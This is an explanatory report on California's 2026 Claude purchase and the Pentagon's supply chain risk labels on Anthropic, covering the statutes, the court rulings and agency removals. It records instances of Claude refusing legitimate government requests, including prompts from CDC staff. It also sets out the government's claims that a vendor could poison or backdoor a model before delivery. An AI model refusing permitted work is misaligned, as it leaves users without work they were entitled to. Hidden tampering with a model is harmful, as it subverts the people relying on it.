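# California's June 2026 Claude purchase and the federal supply chain risk label on Anthropic

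## The purchase and the federal label in outline

On 29 June 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced that every state agency, city and county could buy Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, at half the normal price per seat. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally found that buying from Anthropic created a supply chain risk to national security. By the time Newsom spoke, the US Department of Defense had cancelled its contracts with the company and was removing Claude from its systems.

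The announcement, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026), does not mention the federal finding. Newsom's office presented the agreement as a way to improve public services and train state workers, and pointed out more than once that Anthropic is a Californian company.

The two decisions conflict less directly than they seem to, because California was buying for its own offices, while Hegseth's finding concerned work done by and for the Pentagon. By June a federal judge had also blocked much of what the Trump administration had ordered against Anthropic, including an instruction to every federal agency to stop using its products, though one part of the federal action remained in effect.

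### The parties

Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, develops AI models, publishes research on their effects on society and publicly argues for AI safety. Its main commercial product, Claude, is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to write, summarize and analyze. Claude can also carry out tasks when given access to other software. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The relationship broke down early in 2026 because Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

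Hegseth runs the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Anthropic uses the newer name in its lawsuits. On 27 February, President Donald Trump and Hegseth each posted an order against Anthropic on social media. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (the presidential directive). A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company (the Hegseth directive).

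Newsom announced California's purchase, but the California Department of Technology (CDT), which runs the state's shared technology purchasing, handles the buying. Agencies order Claude through CDT's online portal, Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS). Newsom's office described Claude as the first AI productivity tool that all agencies could get there.

### What a supply chain risk designation is

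A supply chain risk designation is a formal federal finding that buying from a company could let someone sabotage or subvert government systems. For example, a dishonest supplier, or a spy working inside an honest one, could hide a flaw in software or equipment while making or maintaining it, then use the flaw to eavesdrop or shut the product down. The designation allows the government to exclude the company from certain contracts. It is not a criminal charge or a general ban on doing business.

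One of the two laws that Hegseth used, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (part of the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes), defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously insert an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it at any stage from design to maintenance. The adversary's purpose must be to spy on the system or to disrupt or degrade it. National security systems include those that serve intelligence work, military command or weapons.

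Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 with foreign threats in mind. It was concerned that the globalization of the information technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the provision described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 3252 also lacks the usual steps that protect a contractor before the government excludes it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two cases, wrote that this is presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process.

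As of September 2026, Anthropic was the first and only American company to have received the label, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online database of court cases. That explains much of the surprise in March, but it does not settle whether the designation was lawful, because the definition in § 3252 uses the term "adversary", not "foreign adversary".

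### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made two designations on 3 March, which much of the press coverage treats as a single action. One rests on § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other rests on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both gave Anthropic the same label over the same dispute, but a different court could review each.

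In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the legal publication *Lawfare*'s live account of a hearing, Parloff (2026) explains that the litigation was split because the 2018 act requires challenges to a § 4713 designation to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It challenged the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, and the § 3252 designation, the presidential directive and the Hegseth directive before Lin at the federal trial court in San Francisco.

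The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March, Lin blocked the § 3252 designation and both directives (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). Her order did not cover the § 4713 designation, which was not before her. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered it (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

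Both orders still held on 29 June, the day of California's announcement. The § 3252 designation was blocked, and Lin had also blocked the ban on Anthropic across the whole federal government, but the supply chain risk label still applied under § 4713. That designation kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon, though those contractors could still use Claude for their other customers.

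News reports often gave a simpler picture. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, was careful in April to say that the D.C. Circuit had left "at least part" of the designation in place. But Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcoming the D.C. Circuit's "stay", although the court had refused to grant one. The headline of Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), from September, refers to a single blacklisting, although Lin had permanently struck down the § 3252 designation a month earlier.

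### The court terms

Blanche's slip is easy to make, because the two cases moved through different procedures and some of the vocabulary overlaps.

A *preliminary injunction* is an order, made early in a lawsuit, that bars a party from doing something until the court decides the case. The judge considers, among other things, whether the party requesting the order is likely to win and whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before the two social media posts. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by any lawful route.

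A *stay* is a court-ordered pause of an agency's decision, a lower court's order or a whole case. Lin stayed her own injunction for seven days to give the government time to appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later stayed that appeal to wait for the outcome in Washington. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to stay the § 4713 designation, but the court did not grant the stay.

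To win a stay of that last kind, a party must make a strong showing that it is likely to succeed and show that it will suffer irreparable harm without the stay. The court also weighs the harm a stay would do to the other side and the public interest, two factors that merge when the other side is the government. In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but it found that the government's interests weighed more and refused the stay. It expressly left the legality of the designation for later, and the label was still in force on 29 June.

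*Summary judgment* is a final decision without a trial. A judge can grant it when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and only legal questions remain. In San Francisco both sides asked for it, which is why Lin's ruling of 27 August refers to "cross motions". The ruling ended the case in her court, where she had issued a provisional injunction in March.

A *petition for review* asks an appeals court to examine a government agency's decision without a trial court hearing the matter first. The 2018 act requires this route, so the D.C. Circuit was the first court to consider the § 4713 designation.

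Federal appeals courts normally decide cases in panels of three judges. The losing side can then ask the full court to hear the case again, called *rehearing en banc*, but the court can refuse. Anthropic made this request after losing in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The court had not yet decided on the request when that article appeared on 20 November, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still showed the case as open that month.

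### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump and Hegseth post their directives against Anthropic. | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 3 March 2026 | Hegseth designates Anthropic under § 3252 and § 4713. | US District Court for the Northern District of California; D.C. Circuit |
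| 9 March 2026 | Anthropic files its two cases, in San Francisco and Washington. | Parloff; Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 26 March 2026 | Lin blocks the § 3252 designation and both directives. | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 30 March 2026 | Newsom signs Executive Order N-5-26 on AI purchasing. | Office of the Governor of California |
| 8 April 2026 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to stay the § 4713 designation. | D.C. Circuit |
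| 29 June 2026 | Newsom announces the Claude purchase. | Office of the Governor of California |
| 27 August 2026 | Lin holds the § 3252 designation unlawful. | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 25 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 designation. | Reuters |
| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit for rehearing en banc. | Morse |

### The questions the episode raises

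Some of the questions are about the federal side. Why did the Pentagon turn against a supplier it had recently vetted and paid, and why did it choose this label when it could have ended the contract? Which companies and agencies did each designation apply to? How did two federal courts reach opposite conclusions about the same events within a month of each other?

Other questions concern California. Newsom's order of 30 March provides for the state to review federal supply chain risk designations itself, which raises the questions of what such a review can change and whether it played any part in the June purchase. Another is what the state agreed to buy, at what price and on what conditions.

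The last group of questions would matter even if the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon ended. Does a federal designation bind a state that is spending its own money? Does the answer change when the money or the work is partly federal? And what happens when a state and the federal government disagree about whether to trust an AI company?

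## The contract dispute that led to the label

The Pentagon had used Claude for more than a year under Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare before it told the company, in the fall of 2025, to drop the ban. In its April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the § 4713 designation.

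### Claude in government before 2026

From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than ordinary Claude, which may refuse to work with it. Defense contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

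Anthropic limits what Claude does in three ways, which people often confused in later arguments. Training shapes how the model responds, including what it refuses to do. In the commercial version, separate safeguards monitor activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists prohibited uses.

Claude Gov's monitoring is much weaker, according to the August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see and cannot block anything. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for military customers and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so the policy is only a contractual promise. By January 2026 that policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence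 collection, but kept the two usage restrictions.

The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July, and under it Anthropic was to develop prototype AI capabilities for national security. The law firm Goodwin (2026) identifies the agreement as an other transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible arrangement outside most of the usual procurement rules. In August, Anthropic and the GSA announced that all three branches of the federal government could get Claude for $1.

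The usage restrictions were in force throughout, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not identified any potential supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. Government lawyers later pointed to one earlier problem, in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. Still, the episode shows that limits built into a model can obstruct a government user even if no one at Anthropic decides to interfere.

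### The "any lawful use" demand

The negotiations began over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that in September 2025 the Pentagon insisted for the first time on a term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Under that term, Anthropic's own policy would place no limits on their use of Claude beyond those already in law.

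Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans, so a program could be legal and still reach much further than lawmakers had expected. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Claude makes mistakes, and a mistake there could kill American troops or civilians. Better models might eventually resolve that objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse. Anthropic also told Lin's court that removing the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values".

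Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

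By then Hegseth had turned the demand into general policy. In a memorandum of 9 January, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that the "any lawful use" term be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from his own written order.

The argument also became public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for hard limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both mentioned the "noise".

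### The February ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. According to her, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

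Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defense. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

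It is hard to see how both threats could rest on the same assessment of Anthropic, since a government that expects a supplier to sabotage its systems has little reason to force that supplier to keep supplying them. The threats do make sense together as bargaining pressure, because each gave Anthropic a reason not to refuse.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, the day before the deadline. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

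Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that month that the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News reported. If he was right, the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract at all, not about any program the Pentagon planned to run. Trump and Hegseth posted their directives the next day.

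### The Pentagon's case

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the Monday after the two posts. Hegseth signed both designations a day later. The only older document offered in support was a vendor's due diligence report from 26 February, two days after the ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

In Michael's account, the danger grew as the negotiations went on. Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In the last weeks it used the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press. Finally, during active military operations, its leadership questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly permitted. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had become an "unacceptable national security threat".

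Michael also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. He warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He concluded that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into the system).

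The principle behind the memorandum is stronger than some of its details. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress who misuse the military, but not a software company's executives. If Congress has left an operation lawful and the president's chain of command has ordered it, it is strange for a supplier's terms of service to stop it. Even narrow restrictions need interpreting. If a person launches a drone that then selects its own target, a commander may have no time to find out whether the supplier counts that as lethal autonomous warfare.

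Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon on these grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a "mission-critical" AI vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company". Judge Gregory Katsas took a similar view in the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, writing that the president and the defense secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

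Dependence on Claude adds to the worry. The Pentagon and its contractors had built the model into their systems, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove it. A customer in that position cannot leave a supplier as soon as its terms become inconvenient.

Anthropic accepts much of this. Its lawyers have said throughout that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and cancel contracts. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government can just not buy Claude if it does not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) covered the hearing). The objection to a vendor's veto is a good reason not to sign a contract that includes one, but it does not show that the vendor is likely to commit sabotage.

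Government lawyers later argued that ordinary purchasing powers, such as ending the contract, would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, where Claude reaches the Pentagon inside another company's product. That is a plausible reason to want a broader power, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum, and neither he nor Hegseth explained at the time which milder measures they had considered.

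### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

In the litigation, Anthropic rebutted Michael's most alarming claim, that the company could interfere in the middle of an operation. It submitted declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government offered no evidence against them. Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and after deployment the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

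A deployed model is also static, so it cannot degrade by itself in the way Michael's warning about drift implied. Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model, including on prompts that imitate real tasks, before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

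The government changed its argument as this became clear. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. In the later summary judgment briefs, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They warned instead of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version of Claude before delivering it.

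This version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's lack of access after delivery does not protect against something it did before delivery. Nobody can inspect a large language model's billions of numerical settings and predict what it will do in every situation, and testers can try only so many prompts. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

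But the government gave no evidence that the existing tests would miss such tampering. It also did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found any. The Pentagon controls when a new version goes into service, so it could have kept the old one while it investigated. The opacity argument also applies to every large model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on distrust of the company.

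One piece of evidence in the Pentagon's favor concerns Claude itself. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit's majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Military planners have good reason to worry about such refusals, which can happen without remote access or bad intent. But the person typing the request can see them, so they are a poor match for the hidden tampering that the government's lawyers described.

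### Anthropic's conduct

The claim about an "approval role" goes back to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael said in his second declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it sought any control beyond the usage policy.

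Both sides could be describing the same conversation. Anthropic would have been offering to relax a ban in special cases, but to an officer with minutes to act, having to phone a company first would look like asking for permission. Even by Michael's account, officers would have had to call only about the prohibited uses, which would have given Anthropic much less than a general role in the chain of command.

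The evidence that Anthropic questioned a military operation is thin. Michael was referring to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. The government's file does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, thought the use was illegal or immoral, or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before Trump and Hegseth acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to what appears to be the same episode and described it as a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation.

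As for hostility in the press, both Anthropic and Hegseth argued their cases in public. The government later also cited a message that Amodei sent to staff on 27 February, after the Pentagon said it would cut ties. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The message is bitter, but it cannot explain the designations, because the government's own index dates the news article that revealed it to 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed them.

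Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and secretly subverted its systems rather than defy it in public. This answers the charge of sabotage well, but it does less to show that the Pentagon should have felt comfortable relying on a supplier it was openly fighting.

### The email of 4 March

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract. He had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He apparently attached revised language, and he said he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice later that day.

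Government lawyers argued that if the Pentagon had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out, it would have stopped negotiating after the company's public statements. Lin instead treated the email as further evidence that the stated security reasons were a pretext.

The email came two days after Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, and it is difficult to reconcile with the fear that the company would secretly tamper with its models. A company prepared to do that would be no safer after signing a new contract, and the government's own lawyers said the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If Michael believed a signature would solve the problem, his objection was to the missing "any lawful use" term.

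## What the label does and whom it reaches

By the time Hegseth's formal notices arrived on 4 March, Anthropic faced four separate federal actions: two social media posts and two findings under purchasing statutes. They contained different orders for different people, and none included an order to a state, though officials and companies often treated the four as a single ban.

### The four acts

Trump posted the presidential directive on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. He told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and wrote that the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies already using its products, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with civil and criminal consequences, if it was unhelpful during that time. He did not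 mention supply chain risk or cite a statute, and his order went only to federal agencies.

In his post, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which started the formal process. He also barred any "contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military" from all commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately. Under that wording, a company that made boots for the Army and used Claude to answer emails from civilian shoppers would have had to give up either its Army business or Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called this a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on one company through the others that deal with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department switched to a replacement.

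The § 3252 designation was much narrower. Hegseth's letter of 3 March applied to products and services from Anthropic, its subsidiaries and its affiliates when used in the Pentagon's "covered systems", the statute's term for national security systems. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that the designation's legal effect was to exclude Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from procurements involving those systems. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date, though Anthropic had 30 days to appeal.

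The § 4713 designation covered more of the Pentagon's purchasing. As the D.C. Circuit described it in April, it barred Anthropic from all work for the department, whether directly or as a subcontractor. According to Anthropic's brief, the company received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination behind it until 19 March, ten days after going to court.

### How the two statutes differ

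Two sections of the U.S. Code, § 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) and § 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*), let a senior official exclude a supplier from certain federal purchases. The official must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The two sections differ in most other respects.

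| Element | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
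| What the law covers | National security systems and information technology bought for them | Almost all information technology, including cloud services |
| Steps inside the agency | Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Obtain a joint recommendation from the chief acquisition and information officers, and consult the chief information security officer |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
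| Notice to Congress | Yes, with the less intrusive measures considered | Yes, with the less intrusive measures considered |
| Court review | Federal trial courts, with a possible bar if the Pentagon limits disclosure | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Section 4713 is considerably easier than § 3252 to use against an American company because its words "any person" include the company and its employees. An official relying on § 3252 has to explain why a domestic supplier counts as an adversary, but § 4713 doesn't require that explanation.

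Section 4713 also lists more harms, including extracting data, and its word "manipulate" is looser than "subvert". A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain requests could arguably be manipulating how the product functions, but it would be odd to call that subversion. In April the D.C. Circuit listed the meaning of supply chain risk under § 4713 among the case's "novel and difficult questions" and found almost no relevant precedent. The text does clearly bar an agency from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned.

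The second large difference between the two laws is what they protect. Section 3252 applies to national security systems and to technology the Pentagon buys to include in them, if a flaw in that technology could put the larger system at risk. Section 4713 applies to information technology in general, telecommunications, every type of cloud service and any product or service with information technology embedded in it. It also covers the processing of controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified. Section 4713 would cover a chatbot that helps a Pentagon office write its newsletter, but it would be hard to describe that chatbot as part of a national security system.

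Under the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title, the head of each executive agency is responsible for assessing the supply chain risk in what that agency buys and uses. Section 4713 does not let one agency head decide for the whole government. When one agency buys through another, the responsibility usually stays with the agency paying for the product. Agencies are supposed to share what they learn about risks, but Hegseth's finding did not exclude Anthropic from other agencies' contracts, such as the Treasury's. The D.C. Circuit assumed this in April when it wrote that Anthropic's losses could grow if other agencies followed the Pentagon's lead.

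Section 3252 is even narrower. As Lin pointed out, it does not let the defense secretary stop a company from serving other agencies. It also does not let him order all defense contractors to stop dealing with that company, particularly those whose work does not involve national security systems.

### Findings and notice

Until December 2024, § 3252 required the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer to recommend an exclusion jointly, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress then relaxed the law by replacing this requirement with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials". The Pentagon's regulations still contained the older procedure in 2026. This became a problem for the government because Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment.

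Both laws still require agencies to consider less intrusive measures. An agency head must tell the relevant congressional committees which measures the agency considered and why they would not work. For a software supplier, these might include declining to renew a contract or testing each new version more thoroughly before installing it.

Section 4713 normally requires the agency to tell the supplier the basis for the recommendation, as far as national security and law enforcement allow, and then give it 30 days to submit evidence and arguments before the decision. In an urgent case, the agency head can decide first and delay the notice. The agency must then act within 60 days of the decision and, as soon as practicable, notify the supplier, consider its answer and make any appropriate changes.

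Hegseth took the urgent route. The Pentagon later reconsidered, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit on 4 June that it had received the result, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The label stayed in place. Whether the situation was urgent enough to justify the shortcut was a separate dispute. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it on Pentagon work. A military that depends on software may well need months to replace it safely, but the six-month transition makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon could not wait 30 days for the supplier's reply.

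A § 4713 determination is also supposed to get a fresh look every year, and the authority itself expires at the end of 2033.

### What an agency may exclude

Congress authorized a short set of "covered procurement actions", which an agency takes while making a particular purchase, not the blacklist that Hegseth's label suggests. Neither statute uses the word "designation". An agency can reject a supplier that fails a qualification standard for supply chain risk or scores too poorly on that risk when the agency compares bids. It can also refuse to let a main contractor hire the supplier as a subcontractor, or direct the contractor not to consider it. Section 4713 adds a fourth option, finding that the supplier is not a "responsible source", meaning one fit to receive a federal contract.

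The federal purchase generally has to include a requirement about supply chain risk, such as a contract clause or a criterion for judging bids. So a finding under either law allows exclusions from federal purchases but does not make it illegal for anyone to buy from the company. In April the D.C. Circuit was not certain that the Pentagon had taken a covered procurement action against Anthropic. It ordered both sides to address that question because its power to hear the case depended on the answer.

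The rules for going to court also vary. Only the Supreme Court can review a D.C. Circuit ruling on a § 4713 action, and the government can show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

Section 3252 does not assign cases to a special court, but it has an unusual bar on review. If the Pentagon limits what it discloses about its reasons, the statute rules out review by the federal courts and by the Government Accountability Office, which hears bid protests (formal complaints about how an agency awards a contract). An analysis in Lawfare suggested that the bar might protect only the decision to withhold information, leaving the finding of risk open to challenge, and that Anthropic had several ways around the bar even if it covered more. The question mattered much less in practice after the government filed its entire administrative record (the documents behind the decision)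 on Lin's public docket.

### The 180-day removal order

The Pentagon's chief information officer sent department leaders a memorandum on removing Claude, which Lin's order dates to 5 March. Every part of the department had 180 days, or until 1 September, to take Anthropic's products off "all DoW systems and networks". The products also had to come off the lists and marketplaces the department uses to buy technology.

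The memorandum extended the prohibition well beyond national security systems, to all contracts with the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military), and called for the restriction in "all current and future contracts". Its scope is closer to that of § 4713 than that of § 3252, although Lin counted it among the documents that put the § 3252 designation into practice.

The Pentagon did not need either statute for much of the order, because it can stop using a program on its own computers for the same reasons as any other customer. It needed more authority to tell other companies what they could use. On that point, the memorandum dealt with the terms of Pentagon contracts, while Hegseth's earlier post had covered everything a contractor did with Anthropic.

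### How civilian agencies cut off Claude

Neither designation covered purchases by civilian agencies, but many of them dropped Claude within days of Trump's post. On Friday 27 February, the GSA announced that it "stands with the President" and told agencies that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform for giving agencies access to AI. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, blocked Claude that day. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic products. Internal State Department messages included instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

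On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude, saying that its use was "strictly prohibited". On Monday 2 March, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's directive and wrote that his department was ending all use of Anthropic products. By the end of the week, the models were gone from the Treasury's systems. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep its staff from using Anthropic's tools. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to "pull Claude off the website".

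Some agencies were more tentative. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version of Claude, and on 2 March was still asking employees to work out what depended on the tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March "until further guidance". NASA ended at least some access to Claude, and several offices of the Commerce Department removed the products in early March.

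The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, turned off Anthropic's software. It also told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used the company's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

Lin later sorted the agencies by how final their actions were. She found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products: the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments, the GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The evidence did not show that Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission or NASA had reached a final decision. Some other agencies that Anthropic had sued took no relevant action.

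Government lawyers described all this as "internal IT housekeeping". An agency can drop an optional program without a statute or a finding of risk. But it is unusual for so many agencies to drop the same program within a week, and the messages Lin quoted gave Trump's order as the reason, not any of the agencies' own security assessments.

The effects also reached private companies that Trump had not addressed. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

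After Lin blocked the presidential directive on 26 March, civilian agencies were free to use Claude again, though she did not require them to. According to news reports in April, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model then intended for defensive cybersecurity, and NASA had begun deploying it.

### Who was bound: four cases

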